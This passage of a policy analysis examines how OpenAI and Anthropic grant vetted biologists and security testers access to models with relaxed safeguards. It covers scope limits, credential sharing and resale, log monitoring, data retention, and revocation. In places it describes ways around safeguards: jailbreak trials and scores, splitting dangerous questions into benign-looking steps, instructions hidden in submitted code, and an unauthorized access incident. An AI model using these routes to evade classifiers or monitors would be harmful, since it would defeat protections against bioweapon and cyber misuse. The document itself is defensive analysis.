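Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the security tasks that each level of access permits. Access for biologists depends more on their institution and the model they want to use.

| Program | Dates | Who may apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | From about mid-2025 | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
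| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Open by late 2026 | Organizations with a biology research purpose | General-purpose models, for the research described in the application |
| GPT-Rosalind | US from April 16, 2026; worldwide from September 11 | Organizations whose research has a clear public benefit | A model specialized for biology and drug discovery |
| Rosalind Biodefense program | 2026, after GPT-Rosalind's April launch | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated, and small or midsized teams | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |
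| Anthropic's LSVP | First participants by September 2026; open to applications by December | Life scientists at vetted organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

### OpenAI's programs

In its early program, OpenAI allowed approved institutions "more detailed responses in dual-use areas" but still blocked anything associated with weaponization "or other acute risks." It gave no examples of either, so institutions could learn where the limit was only by having requests blocked.

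The newer tier for general-purpose models comes with a contract. In it, OpenAI limits customers to "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" research that they described in their approved application. Such research may include:

- biomedical research
- clinical and public-health work
- development of treatments, vaccines, diagnostics and medical countermeasures
- genomics, bioinformatics and other computational biology
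- support for laboratory research
- biosafety, biosecurity and responsible-research work
- regulatory, quality-assurance and compliance work
- scientific education under an institution's supervision
- life-sciences diligence, which presumably means assessing biotech companies for investors or buyers

OpenAI directs organizations that need more biological capability to GPT-Rosalind, a model it built to review literature, propose hypotheses and plan experiments. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. Researchers without approval can get some of the benefit from a free OpenAI plugin that connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

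OpenAI also pays for some defensive work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, the Rosalind Biodefense program supports vetted developers who build tools for early warning, diagnostics and vaccine development. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI. Two other participants, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, use the model to screen DNA sequences for signs of danger.

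### How narrowly the terms limit a user

A developer could limit an approved biologist by topic, by her institution's mission or by project. OpenAI's biology tier does a little of each. Its list of activities is the weakest limit, because it includes "biomedical research," which covers nearly everything a medical school does, and doesn't exclude any pathogen, toxin or type of experiment. Once a large university has passed the mission test, the test doesn't distinguish between its projects.

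The tightest limit is that customers must keep to the research described in their application, so a broadly worded application allows more. An institute that applied for help with an influenza vaccine would probably breach the contract by asking about an unrelated toxin, but the same question would be fine if its application had said "infectious disease and toxin research." Customers must also tell OpenAI in writing when the information in their application changes, so they should report a new line of research. OpenAI's terms don't mention a filter fitted to each customer's project, so enforcement probably depends on somebody comparing the application with the conversations afterwards.

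OpenAI's biodefense program is more selective about projects. It seeks those that use AI to speed up or scale defensive research, for example by combining data sets, running simulations or designing protocols. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered credits for using Claude models approved for biology, and projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions." Under the rules of its broader AI for Science program, Anthropic also checks applications for biosecurity concerns before awarding credits.

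A project limit gives a reviewer something definite to judge and makes an intruder easier to notice, since questions about other diseases stand out. But research changes direction, so a scientist who finds an unexpected toxin in a patient's sample would need new approval before investigating it. A drug company with hundreds of projects would need hundreds of approvals. Limits by mission are much easier to run, which is probably why the larger programs rely on them.

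### Anthropic's program for life scientists

Anthropic's program for biologists, the LSVP, sounds more cautious than the company's June plan to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for them. Anthropic says the program offers "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work," so some blocks evidently remain. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by IntuitionLabs, a firm that advises life-science companies on AI, reports, citing Anthropic's developer documentation, that Mythos 5.1 still ran classifiers for the same categories of danger as Fable 5. Its settings were presumably more lenient.

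In early September, the LSVP was an invitation-only beta for advanced researchers. R&D World, a trade publication, noted that Anthropic had not identified its partners in the US government. Applications had opened by December.

The program covers Opus and Sonnet as well as the stronger Mythos models, and the choice of model may matter less than the safeguards. In Anthropic's test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. For that task at least, an exemption on Opus gives a user nearly as much ability as one on Mythos. Offering an applicant the weaker model therefore wouldn't do much to limit the harm from a mistaken approval.

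### Why biology is harder to scope than security

The security programs rely on permission, because a network's owner can agree to an attack on it. An experiment with a pathogen could harm anyone who might catch the disease, and nobody can consent on their behalf. When OpenAI requires research to be "institutionally authorized," the permission comes from the institution that wants to do the work, not from the people it could harm.

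Software can also be repaired. Once users install a patch, an exploit for the old flaw stops working, which is why a head start for defenders was worth having in Project Glasswing. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous keeps working for as long as anyone has a copy, even if the developer closes the account of the biologist who got it from the model. The nearest equivalent to a patch is a new vaccine or drug, and OpenAI says a drug usually takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from target identification to US approval.

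An attacker can also hide harmful intent by asking about ordinary research steps one at a time. One of the seven threats Anthropic considered in May 2025 was a person who assembles dangerous help from questions about "seemingly benign topics." Anthropic thought this was unlikely to succeed because it had designed its classifiers to catch such attempts, but that reason is much weaker for an account with relaxed biology classifiers.

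Malicious applicants may also have genuine credentials. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such a state could apply through a real laboratory with real publications.

### Who checks a vaccine project

Suppose a US university wants a model's help with a live vaccine against a dangerous virus. OpenAI or Anthropic can check who is applying, whether the university does vaccine research, and whether its scientists' later questions fit that work. Neither company can tell from a conversation whether the laboratory can contain the virus or whether the staff are properly trained.

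A university's institutional biosafety committee oversees hazardous experiments but doesn't normally read the scientists' conversations with an AI model. Where a country has rules on dual-use research, they typically also require the institution to identify experiments whose results others could misuse, and to agree on precautions with whoever funds the work. The institution and the funder should decide whether such an experiment goes ahead. An AI company isn't well placed to make that decision, though it can still decline to help.

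The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, requires institutions that receive its grants to have a biosafety committee. Under the current rules, which NIH (2026) compares with a proposed replacement, an institution must register its committee with NIH and report serious problems within 30 days, or immediately if someone may have been exposed in a high-containment laboratory. These rules apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so the vaccine team's experiments might fall outside them if it worked only with the natural virus. The Federal Select Agent Program could still apply.

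The replacement proposed in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would close that gap by extending the rules to all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would also cut paperwork for low-risk research. NIH issued the request on August 19 and took comments until October 19.

Even the broader version of the rules would cover only research "in laboratory settings," so a scientist could develop a complete experimental plan with an AI model before the committee hears of the project. The rules are also a condition of NIH funding, so they don't bind a private company that receives none. In either case, the AI developer may be the only outsider able to notice a problem.

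A developer could narrow this gap by asking to see the biosafety committee's approval before relaxing safeguards for the riskiest projects. OpenAI's contract already lets the company request documents, but doesn't mention such committees. The NIH proposal would make some of the checking easier by requiring each institution to have a written assurance, approved by NIH and renewed every four years, and to post its committee's current membership online.

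A biosafety committee's approval would be limited evidence that the scientists can be trusted. Biosafety rules exist mainly to prevent accidents and releases, so a committee can approve the containment without asking whether one of the scientists might misuse the results.

### How much unrestricted models help

Even a complete answer causes no harm until someone acts on it, so the harm from approving the wrong person depends on how much more that person could do with the model's help. The published trials mostly involve beginners.

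In May 2025 Anthropic reported preliminary results from a trial in which 24 people planned how to acquire a dangerous virus. The trial examined one recently discovered jailbreak, and Anthropic considered it further evidence that even a successful jailbreak can leave a model much less capable. A wrongly approved user wouldn't face that loss of capability. However, the trial was small and measured only plans.

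*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a larger trial, conducted in the laboratory with 153 novices. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that a lack of practical skill held beginners back more than missing information did, and that wrongly approving a beginner in mid-2025 would probably have done less damage than the planning results might imply. The finding doesn't rule out a small benefit, and much stronger models have come out since.

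A trial that finds little benefit for novices provides almost no evidence about the risk of approving trained scientists. Vetting turns away most beginners and lets in scientists with laboratories, so the dangerous mistake is to approve a trained person who means harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has one chance in 10,000 of making a weapon and a model doubles it. The added risk is one in 10,000. If a trained scientist starts with one chance in 100 and the model raises it by only a tenth, the added risk is one in 1,000, ten times as much.

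Newer results suggest that models now help experts too. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared it with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at writing new sequences. OpenAI counted the best of ten attempts, which raises the model's ranking, and neither task was dangerous. Still, an experienced attacker might want a model that is skilled at designing sequences, though a beginner couldn't do much with that skill.

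SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in its benchmark, according to IntuitionLabs. There is no comparable figure for accounts in the LSVP. If the program's looser settings let through even a modest share of those prompts, vetting would have to replace the lost protection.

Anthropic reserves its higher risk category for models that could substitute for human experts in creating new or heavily modified biological threats. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's November judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that level, but doubted that tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance. For now, a wrong approval would probably do harm mainly by speeding up the work of someone who already has much of the necessary skill. If a later model crossed the threshold,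 a wrong approval could also provide expertise the user lacked, and Anthropic would have good reason to review its existing approvals.

### Chemistry

None of these programs is for chemistry alone. OpenAI designed GPT-Rosalind partly for chemistry and tested it on reaction mechanisms, but its list of approved activities for its general-purpose models doesn't mention chemistry. A medicinal chemist could probably qualify under the list's entry for developing treatments. Anthropic groups chemistry with biology when it blocks requests. As of early September 2026, Fable 5.1 passed blocked questions about "biology, chemistry, and life sciences" to Opus 5, according to the help page that IntuitionLabs quotes.

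This leaves some chemists without an obvious place to apply. Someone who develops pesticides or industrial solvents may ask about toxic compounds as often as a drug researcher does, but "life science professional" doesn't naturally describe her job. NIH's proposed rules have a similar gap. They would cover toxins but don't list synthetic chemicals, so a biosafety committee might not review her work.

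The evidence on misuse is also thinner for chemistry, since both trials with novices concerned biology. The most useful published figures come from Anthropic's 2025 public challenge on chemical weapons, in which graders gave points for details that an unrestricted model's answers usually contained. Across the eight questions, the unrestricted model averaged about 7.0 and the successful jailbreaks about 4.8. The gap partly reflects the rules, which let participants move on as soon as they had a passing answer. On one question, the jailbreaks scored higher. Even so, a malicious chemist exempt from the challenge's classifiers would probably get fuller answers than the jailbreakers did.

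## Credentials, shared accounts and resale

The developer approves a person or team, but its systems check only a login or an API key and relax the safeguards for anyone who presents it. A malicious chemist who can use an approved user's account therefore doesn't need to pass any vetting.

### How access reaches someone nobody vetted

The simplest way for vetted access to reach unvetted people is a shared login. An approved tester lends his account to a colleague with a deadline, or a small firm shares one password across the office. Nobody means harm, but the developer sees several people's activity under one name, which makes it harder to notice when one of them does something the vetted person never would.

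API keys pass between people more easily than logins, because anyone who copies one can usually use it from another computer. Programmers sometimes leak them by accident. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that any visitor to a web page can read a key in its code. Some older Anthropic keys belong to a workspace instead of a person, and they keep working after the employee who created them leaves.

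Outsiders can also gain access through an employee, by taking control of her laptop or by bribing or threatening her. Stronger login security helps against a thief with a stolen password, but a bribed employee can log in normally and type an outsider's questions.

Unvetted people can also gain access through a customer's business. A security company might build a scanner on the exempted model and let its clients type instructions into it, which would give every client much of the exemption. A dishonest customer could sell access by relaying strangers' requests through its own account for a fee. To the developer, this would look like heavy use by a single vetted, paying customer.

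### Stolen accounts compared with bad applicants

In the invented vetting example, reviewers admitted about 9,500 people, including one malicious applicant. If theft or careless sharing then compromises 1% of the admitted accounts each year, that is about 95 accounts, compared with the one that reviewers approved by mistake.

Most account thieves probably want free use of the model or something to sell, so 95 exposed accounts don't mean 95 attackers. But if even one account reached someone with the same aims as the malicious applicant, theft would have doubled the number of dangerous users. Stricter vetting wouldn't help much then, because catching 99% of malicious applicants instead of 90% would keep out only 0.9 more on average, while halving the compromise rate would protect about 47 accounts a year. The 1% compromise rate is a guess, and security professionals may well protect their accounts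 better than that.

The length of each compromise matters as much as the number of compromises. If nobody notices the malicious applicant for a year, he has 365 days of access. If each of the 95 thieves keeps an account for 60 days, they have 5,700 days in total. If they instead steal keys that expire after seven days, and each theft happens at a random point in the key's life, each thief has three and a half days of access on average, or about 330 days for all 95. Short-lived keys would therefore cut the exposure from theft to roughly that of the one malicious applicant, provided the thieves can't steal the next key too.

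A few days of access are much more useful to someone who wants to break into a company than to someone building a biological weapon. A model can write an exploit in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic estimates that building a biological weapon requires weeks or months of guidance.

### Security controls in the CVP

Anthropic requires more security of CVP members at each tier. The table gives the terms it had posted as of December 2, 2026.

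| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind; phishing-resistant from December 15 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys, as the applicant attests | New keys at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from December 15 | New keys at least every seven days | New keys at least every seven days |
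| API keys, in the Console's setup rules | Seven-day limit; no keys after December 15 | No keys | No keys |
| Company-domain accounts and organization-controlled devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outbound network controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Background checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection | No | No | Yes |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

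Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password. A code sent by text message counts, but an attacker can trick a user into typing the code on a fake login page. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, work only on the genuine site, so an attacker can't use a fake page to capture a usable login. From December 15, the requirement to use phishing-resistant methods will also apply to the lowest tier.

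Company accounts and devices make it harder for an employee to take her access to another job or use it on an infected home computer. Outbound network controls limit where a company's machines can send data, which may stop malware from sending a stolen credential to an attacker. Background checks are the only item on the list aimed mainly at the employee, and they cover only her past conduct.

Anthropic can check some of these controls itself. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an exemption applies only to traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements, and the Console flags each unmet requirement. For background checks and company devices, Anthropic relies on the customer's attestation. It also holds the customer responsible for ensuring that anyone the customer adds later meets the same standard.

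In early October, Anthropic told existing CVP customers that their current access would keep its old terms, including the old security requirements, while it moved them to the new tiers for newer models.

### Do the higher tiers allow API keys?

Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team and Specialized Access to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but under its setup instructions for the Console, both tiers "need API keys turned off."

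The attestation probably covers the whole organization, which may use keys for ordinary work in other workspaces, while the Console rule covers the exempted workspace. Two other details support this reading. In its early October rules, Anthropic gave only Defense Access customers until December 15 to stop using keys, which suggests the higher tiers already couldn't use them. When a request from an exempted workspace fails to authenticate, Anthropic tells the user to check a single sign-on session or a federated token, and doesn't mention keys. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between the two rules, but an applicant for either tier should plan to work without keys in the Console.

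It recommends Workload Identity Federation as the replacement. A customer's program proves its identity to a system the customer already trusts, such as its cloud provider, and receives a signed token. The program exchanges that token for a short-lived one from Anthropic, which the software automatically replaces before it expires. The customer no longer has a permanent Anthropic key that somebody could copy.

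Anthropic warns that if the company keeps a permanent cloud password that can produce new tokens, that password "can still undermine" this protection. A thief who finds it can keep obtaining new tokens, so access would last as long as the password does instead of the three and a half days in the example above.

### Seat limits

The caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many people can lose or misuse a credential. If each person has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise is about 22% for a team of 25 and about 53% for a team of 75. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an intruder who gets into one colleague's computer often reaches others.

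Anthropic counts every administrator of a Console organization as a seat, even those who do no testing. A company with 70 testers and eight other administrators would exceed the Red Team limit. A company that exceeds its limit immediately loses CVP access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. This is a good reason to have few administrators, as is the fact that an administrator can let other people in.

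A cap on seats can also encourage the account sharing it is meant to limit. If a red team of 90 has only 75 seats, some of the 15 people without one may borrow a colleague's login. Phishing-resistant authentication makes this inconvenient but doesn't prevent it, because the colleague can sign in and hand over the laptop.

### OpenAI's hardware keys

OpenAI has concentrated on individual accounts, which have no employer to protect them. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individual TAC members using the company's most permissive models would have to turn on a stricter login setting starting June 1. The setting disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions, and alerts the user to new logins.

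OpenAI then tightened the rule. In July, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that members without a hardware-backed passkey by September 1 would go back to default model access. OpenAI later gave the deadline as October 1.

OpenAI requires a physical key whose secret can't be copied, synced or backed up to another device, so a passkey stored in a phone or a password manager doesn't qualify. Ten people could use copies of the same passkey, but they would have to pass a physical key around. The owner can still share access by lending the key or signing in on a friend's computer.

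OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells organizations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. By default, programs that call GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from IP addresses the organization has listed in advance. OpenAI still lets approved programs use API keys, but a key works with Daybreak only if it belongs to an enabled project.

An address list prevents most outsiders from using a stolen key, while Anthropic's approach removes the key. The list works as soon as a key is stolen, whereas a thief may be able to use a seven-day key for almost a week. But the list does not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the company's network.

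### What the contracts forbid

The August 2026 TAC contract covers what OpenAI calls approved access credentials, meaning the organization's ID, its API keys and the IDs of approved users. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it and may not share the credentials with third parties. It also needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell access to the capabilities, even if it keeps its keys secret and only relays other people's requests. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with the credentials and must notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorized use.

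The same contract has stricter terms for government work, which also prohibit resale, proxying (relaying requests for someone else), embedding (building the model into another product) and "downstream third-party use." By late November, OpenAI's list of what Daybreak prohibits for all customers included resale, proxying, embedding and downstream access.

These terms give an honest company a clear rule to teach its staff. Someone who planned from the start to sell access would sign them too, so the terms help against that person mainly after OpenAI has noticed the sale.

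Daybreak Red is meant for penetration testing, among other things, but OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from its definition of internal use. A firm that tests its clients' networks would therefore be wise to ask about OpenAI's separate partner program before relying on ordinary approval.

### Serving clients without giving them the model

Anthropic has the same problem and is more explicit about it. A CVP tier covers work on the customer's own code, products and systems, as well as independent bug bounty research by individuals. Red Team Access is designed partly for testing firms, but a firm needs a second approval before using it for clients. Each service or product needs its own application, and serving clients without approval is grounds for removal.

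The rules depend on whether the client can instruct the model and whether the client can see the model's output before anyone edits or filters it.

| Kind of external use | Can the client prompt the model? | Can the client see raw output? | Status on December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | No; the provider's staff operate it | No; staff review the finished work | Open to applications |
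| Constrained product | No; the client can only use set functions | No | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Yes, in a typical case | Yes, in a typical case | Not available |

A product counts as unconstrained if the client can write prompts or read raw output. Writing prompts lets the client ask for anything the exemption permits, almost as if Anthropic had approved the client directly. A client who can only read raw output has less control but may still receive a working exploit that the provider never meant to hand over.

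When a testing firm examines a hospital's network as a managed service, its own testers instruct Claude, and someone at the firm reads everything before the hospital receives a report or repaired code. With a constrained product, the hospital might start a scan itself, and software rather than a person would decide how much of the result to show. This may explain why Anthropic opened managed services first. In early October it was only collecting expressions of interest in constrained products. By December it accepted applications for them, but only at the lowest tier.

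Claude Security works similarly, returning what Anthropic calls "detailed findings rather than raw outputs." The findings can still be sensitive, because a client could submit someone else's software and receive a list of its flaws. A client might also hide instructions for the model in the submitted code, so the provider has to test whether such instructions can make the model go beyond the service's fixed functions.

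In October, Anthropic asked for three things for managed services: a description of who operates the model and what clients receive, six security commitments, and the name of a company officer who signs off. It now aims to decide on such applications in about a week.

OpenAI's partner program is similar. In its managed services, trained partner staff stay "hands-on-keyboard" while clients receive the outcome. In product integrations, partners put approved capabilities into limited workflows with "curated outputs." Partners build and test these products with OpenAI's engineers, so OpenAI can examine the limits on each product before clients use it.

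### The Mythos Preview leak

The best-documented case of unauthorized use of a restricted model began the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

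The group had reportedly used the model regularly for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

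Stricter customer vetting would not have prevented the leak, because the leak did not involve a stolen customer key or a careless Glasswing partner. But it shows how long unauthorized use can continue, even with a model its developer considered too dangerous to release. A thief with two weeks of access could do a great deal of harm through cyberattacks.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the Discord case is weak evidence for that. His point about the number of people with access is stronger, and it applies to any program that counts approved companies instead of people. When Anthropic later added about 150 organizations to the project, *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that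 each would have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

### Looking for leaked keys

In May 2025, Anthropic planned to judge whether its access controls were still adequate using its investigators' reports of keys leaked from exempted organizations. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its safety case, a senior official would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That deadline applied to the controls as a whole, and Anthropic could presumably disable a leaked key much sooner.

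This kind of search works best on long-lived keys, because thieves have time to advertise them and buyers have reason to want them. A seven-day key may expire before an investigator finds the advertisement. As Anthropic removes keys from the CVP, sellers will have to offer stolen logins or relayed access instead, and a seller who relays requests never has to show anyone a key. Investigators could pose as buyers and send a recognizable request, which Anthropic could look for in its logs to identify the account. Anthropic might also spot a reseller from the logs alone, because one approved tester would seem to work day and night on dozens of unrelated targets.

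## Monitoring, expiry and revocation

Anthropic has to keep logs if it wants to search them for resellers. Once a developer stops blocking an approved user's requests, its main remaining protection is to store the conversations, search them with software for signs of misuse, and have a person review what the software flags.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A real-time classifier has to decide while the user waits. Offline monitors review stored conversations, so they can take longer and use more compute. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its offline monitors performed better for this reason. However, offline monitors can't withhold an answer the user has already received.

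Stored conversations also reveal patterns that no single request contains. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any one variation might look like an oddly worded question. Requests made with stolen credentials may also look normal until someone compares them with the account owner's usual activity.

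Monitoring is harder for exempted accounts than for ordinary ones. Anthropic's software searches for attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, which is also what red teams are hired to do. If the software flags every exploit, reviewers will spend their time on approved work, but if it lets exploits pass, they may miss a customer who has started attacking targets without permission. Like the classifier, reviewers usually don't have the contract that shows which attacks are authorized.

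### Anthropic's retention rule and its exceptions

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had given offline monitoring less priority, but by June it was relying much more on stored data. Since June 9, it has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days on every platform, then deleted them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Employees can't read this data by default. When the software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Because the rule is tied to the model, it also covers biologists who use Mythos through the LSVP.

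The CVP requires data retention for its Opus and Sonnet models too. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, customers with zero data retention weren't eligible for the program. By July they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Since October, organizations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to use every model in the CVP with zero data retention, but only for internal work.

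Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes zero data retention on Fable as a temporary arrangement for eligible businesses, which the company may withdraw in response to misuse. It adds that real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. These offer less protection against misuse by a CVP member, because the CVP relaxes the cyber classifiers. A red team with zero data retention could get a working exploit without being blocked, and the conversation would not be stored. This is probably the least supervised arrangement in the program, since Anthropic would be relying on its vetting, the model's trained refusals and whatever its automated systems caught as the request went through.

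Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, keeps retained conversations in Amazon's systems and doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the CVP requires by default. As of December 2, Anthropic therefore allowed the CVP on Bedrock only for organizations with a retention exemption, whose conversations aren't stored. This is consistent with other platforms, where exempt customers don't face human review either. But it excludes companies that are willing to have their conversations stored and reviewed, and limits the program on Bedrock to the members Anthropic can observe least. Google's Agent Platform doesn't have this problem, because customers there must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

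### Storing the data with the customer

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which the company announced in September 2026. Under EFS, the customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic and sends flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the conversations. Anthropic hoped to make EFS broadly available in the fall, but it was still not generally available on December 2.

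OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but EFS would largely remove that difference. When the software flags a conversation, OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of the alert, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately. Customers that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic had no equivalent condition for CVP members with zero data retention, since EFS wasn't ready.

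| Arrangement, late 2026 | Where the conversations are stored | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Flagged conversations, where the platform supports human review |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Not stored | No past conversations |
| Anthropic, EFS with every option on (planned) | In the customer's cloud | No conversations; flags go to the customer |
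| OpenAI, standard retention | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days in most cases | Logs that may include prompts and answers |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | On infrastructure the customer controls | Category and severity of alerts |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the company also receives a limited signal when EFS flags something. Without one, Anthropic would have little basis for withdrawing an exemption unless the customer reported the problem.

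When a bank reviews its own flags, its security team knows which tests the bank has authorized, so it can recognize an employee who has gone beyond them, or a stranger using an employee's login, faster than Anthropic's reviewers could. But customer review is much worse if the customer is a front company or its managers are misusing the model, because the flags then go to the people who caused them. The developer would therefore have to vet organizations more strictly to make up for the loss of outside review. Category and severity alerts like OpenAI's are a reasonable compromise, because the developer can at least suspend a customer that keeps setting off serious alerts.

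OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity." Its staff may then read the conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before making this change, which is fair to honest businesses but also alerts any customer that is misusing the model.

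Even standard retention covers only part of a long project. If someone spread questions about a weapon evenly over 90 days, a 30-day store would hold about a third of them at any time. Flagging a conversation preserves it, but Anthropic may already have deleted the earlier ones that would have explained it.

### Duties to report problems

Some warning signs never appear in a user's conversations with the model. A customer such as a laboratory may know that someone has stolen a laptop, or that a researcher has been asking colleagues for materials his project doesn't need. The developer hears about these only if the customer reports them.

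OpenAI's general contract of May 2025 asks customers to report unauthorized access "promptly." Its terms for biology research set a 24-hour deadline for reporting unauthorized access, misuse or any breach of the terms. OpenAI also treats a failure to report changes to the application as a material breach of the contract. An institution could commit such a breach by not reporting that the person responsible for insider threats has left, or that the vaccine project it described has ended.

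A short reporting deadline is useful in biology, because a report on the first day could interrupt a long project. But the deadline starts only when somebody becomes suspicious, and the institution has a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI may respond by suspending the whole program for that customer, without a refund. A department head who reports one colleague could cause everyone else to lose access. OpenAI could make reporting easier by promising to suspend only the person concerned where possible, but its terms don't include this.

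Anthropic's public rules for the CVP don't set a deadline for reporting incidents, although the terms that applicants accept in its portal may.

### How a developer withdraws access

Anthropic has kept the right to end exemptions since it first offered them, but it has described the grounds differently over time.

| Date | When Anthropic may act | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Potential misuse, or work outside the exemption's scope | Turn the classifiers back on |
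| September 2, 2026 | Activity outside the approved uses | Revoke or narrow the exemption |
| Early October 2026 | No grounds stated | Review, narrow or withdraw it |
| December 2, 2026 | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies | Review, narrow or withdraw it, "in our sole discretion" |

The December wording mentions a violation, but Anthropic alone decides whether one has occurred, so the wording limits the company less than it seems to. OpenAI has even broader power over biology customers. It may take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including demanding more documents or adding conditions.

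Narrowing an exemption is often better than ending it. A developer that notices one strange request from a hospital's security team could turn some classifiers back on while it asks for an explanation, so that the hospital still has some help during what might be a real attack. Broad discretion lets the developer act quickly on weak evidence, which is useful when an exempted account may have been stolen. But it also leaves the customer unable to predict what will trigger a suspension, and neither company's published rules guarantee a warning, a hearing or a decision by a certain date.

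Access can also end without any suspicion of misuse. Individual members of OpenAI's program can lose approval if they turn off the required login protections, no longer have a qualifying hardware key registered, or switch to an ineligible plan. Fixing the problem doesn't restore access. According to OpenAI, a user who lost it over account security must verify her identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may refuse her. She keeps her ordinary account and her old chats.

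### Expiry and renewal

The published rules for the CVP, Daybreak and OpenAI's biology tier set no expiry date for approvals and no schedule for rechecking customers. The approval email Anthropic sent a CVP member in September has no end date either. OpenAI can ask biology customers for further documents "throughout the access period," but doesn't define how long that period is. Its terms also don't require an end date for a project, although the duty to report changes should cover a project that finishes.

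Some approvals will end or change because the models and security rules they depend on change or are withdrawn. For instance, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and customers will have to move to another model they have permission to use. Customers have a reason to update their software when a model is retired, but no one will necessarily check whether those customers are still trustworthy.

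Anthropic could have done such a check in October 2026, when it combined Project Glasswing and the old CVP, as announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Instead, it moved Glasswing members to Specialized Access without reapproval "for current models," which suggests that future models might require a new review. Some members had joined only months earlier, so skipping the check to avoid interrupting their work was defensible. As a permanent policy it would be weak, because the longest-approved users in the most permissive tier would have gone the longest without a check.

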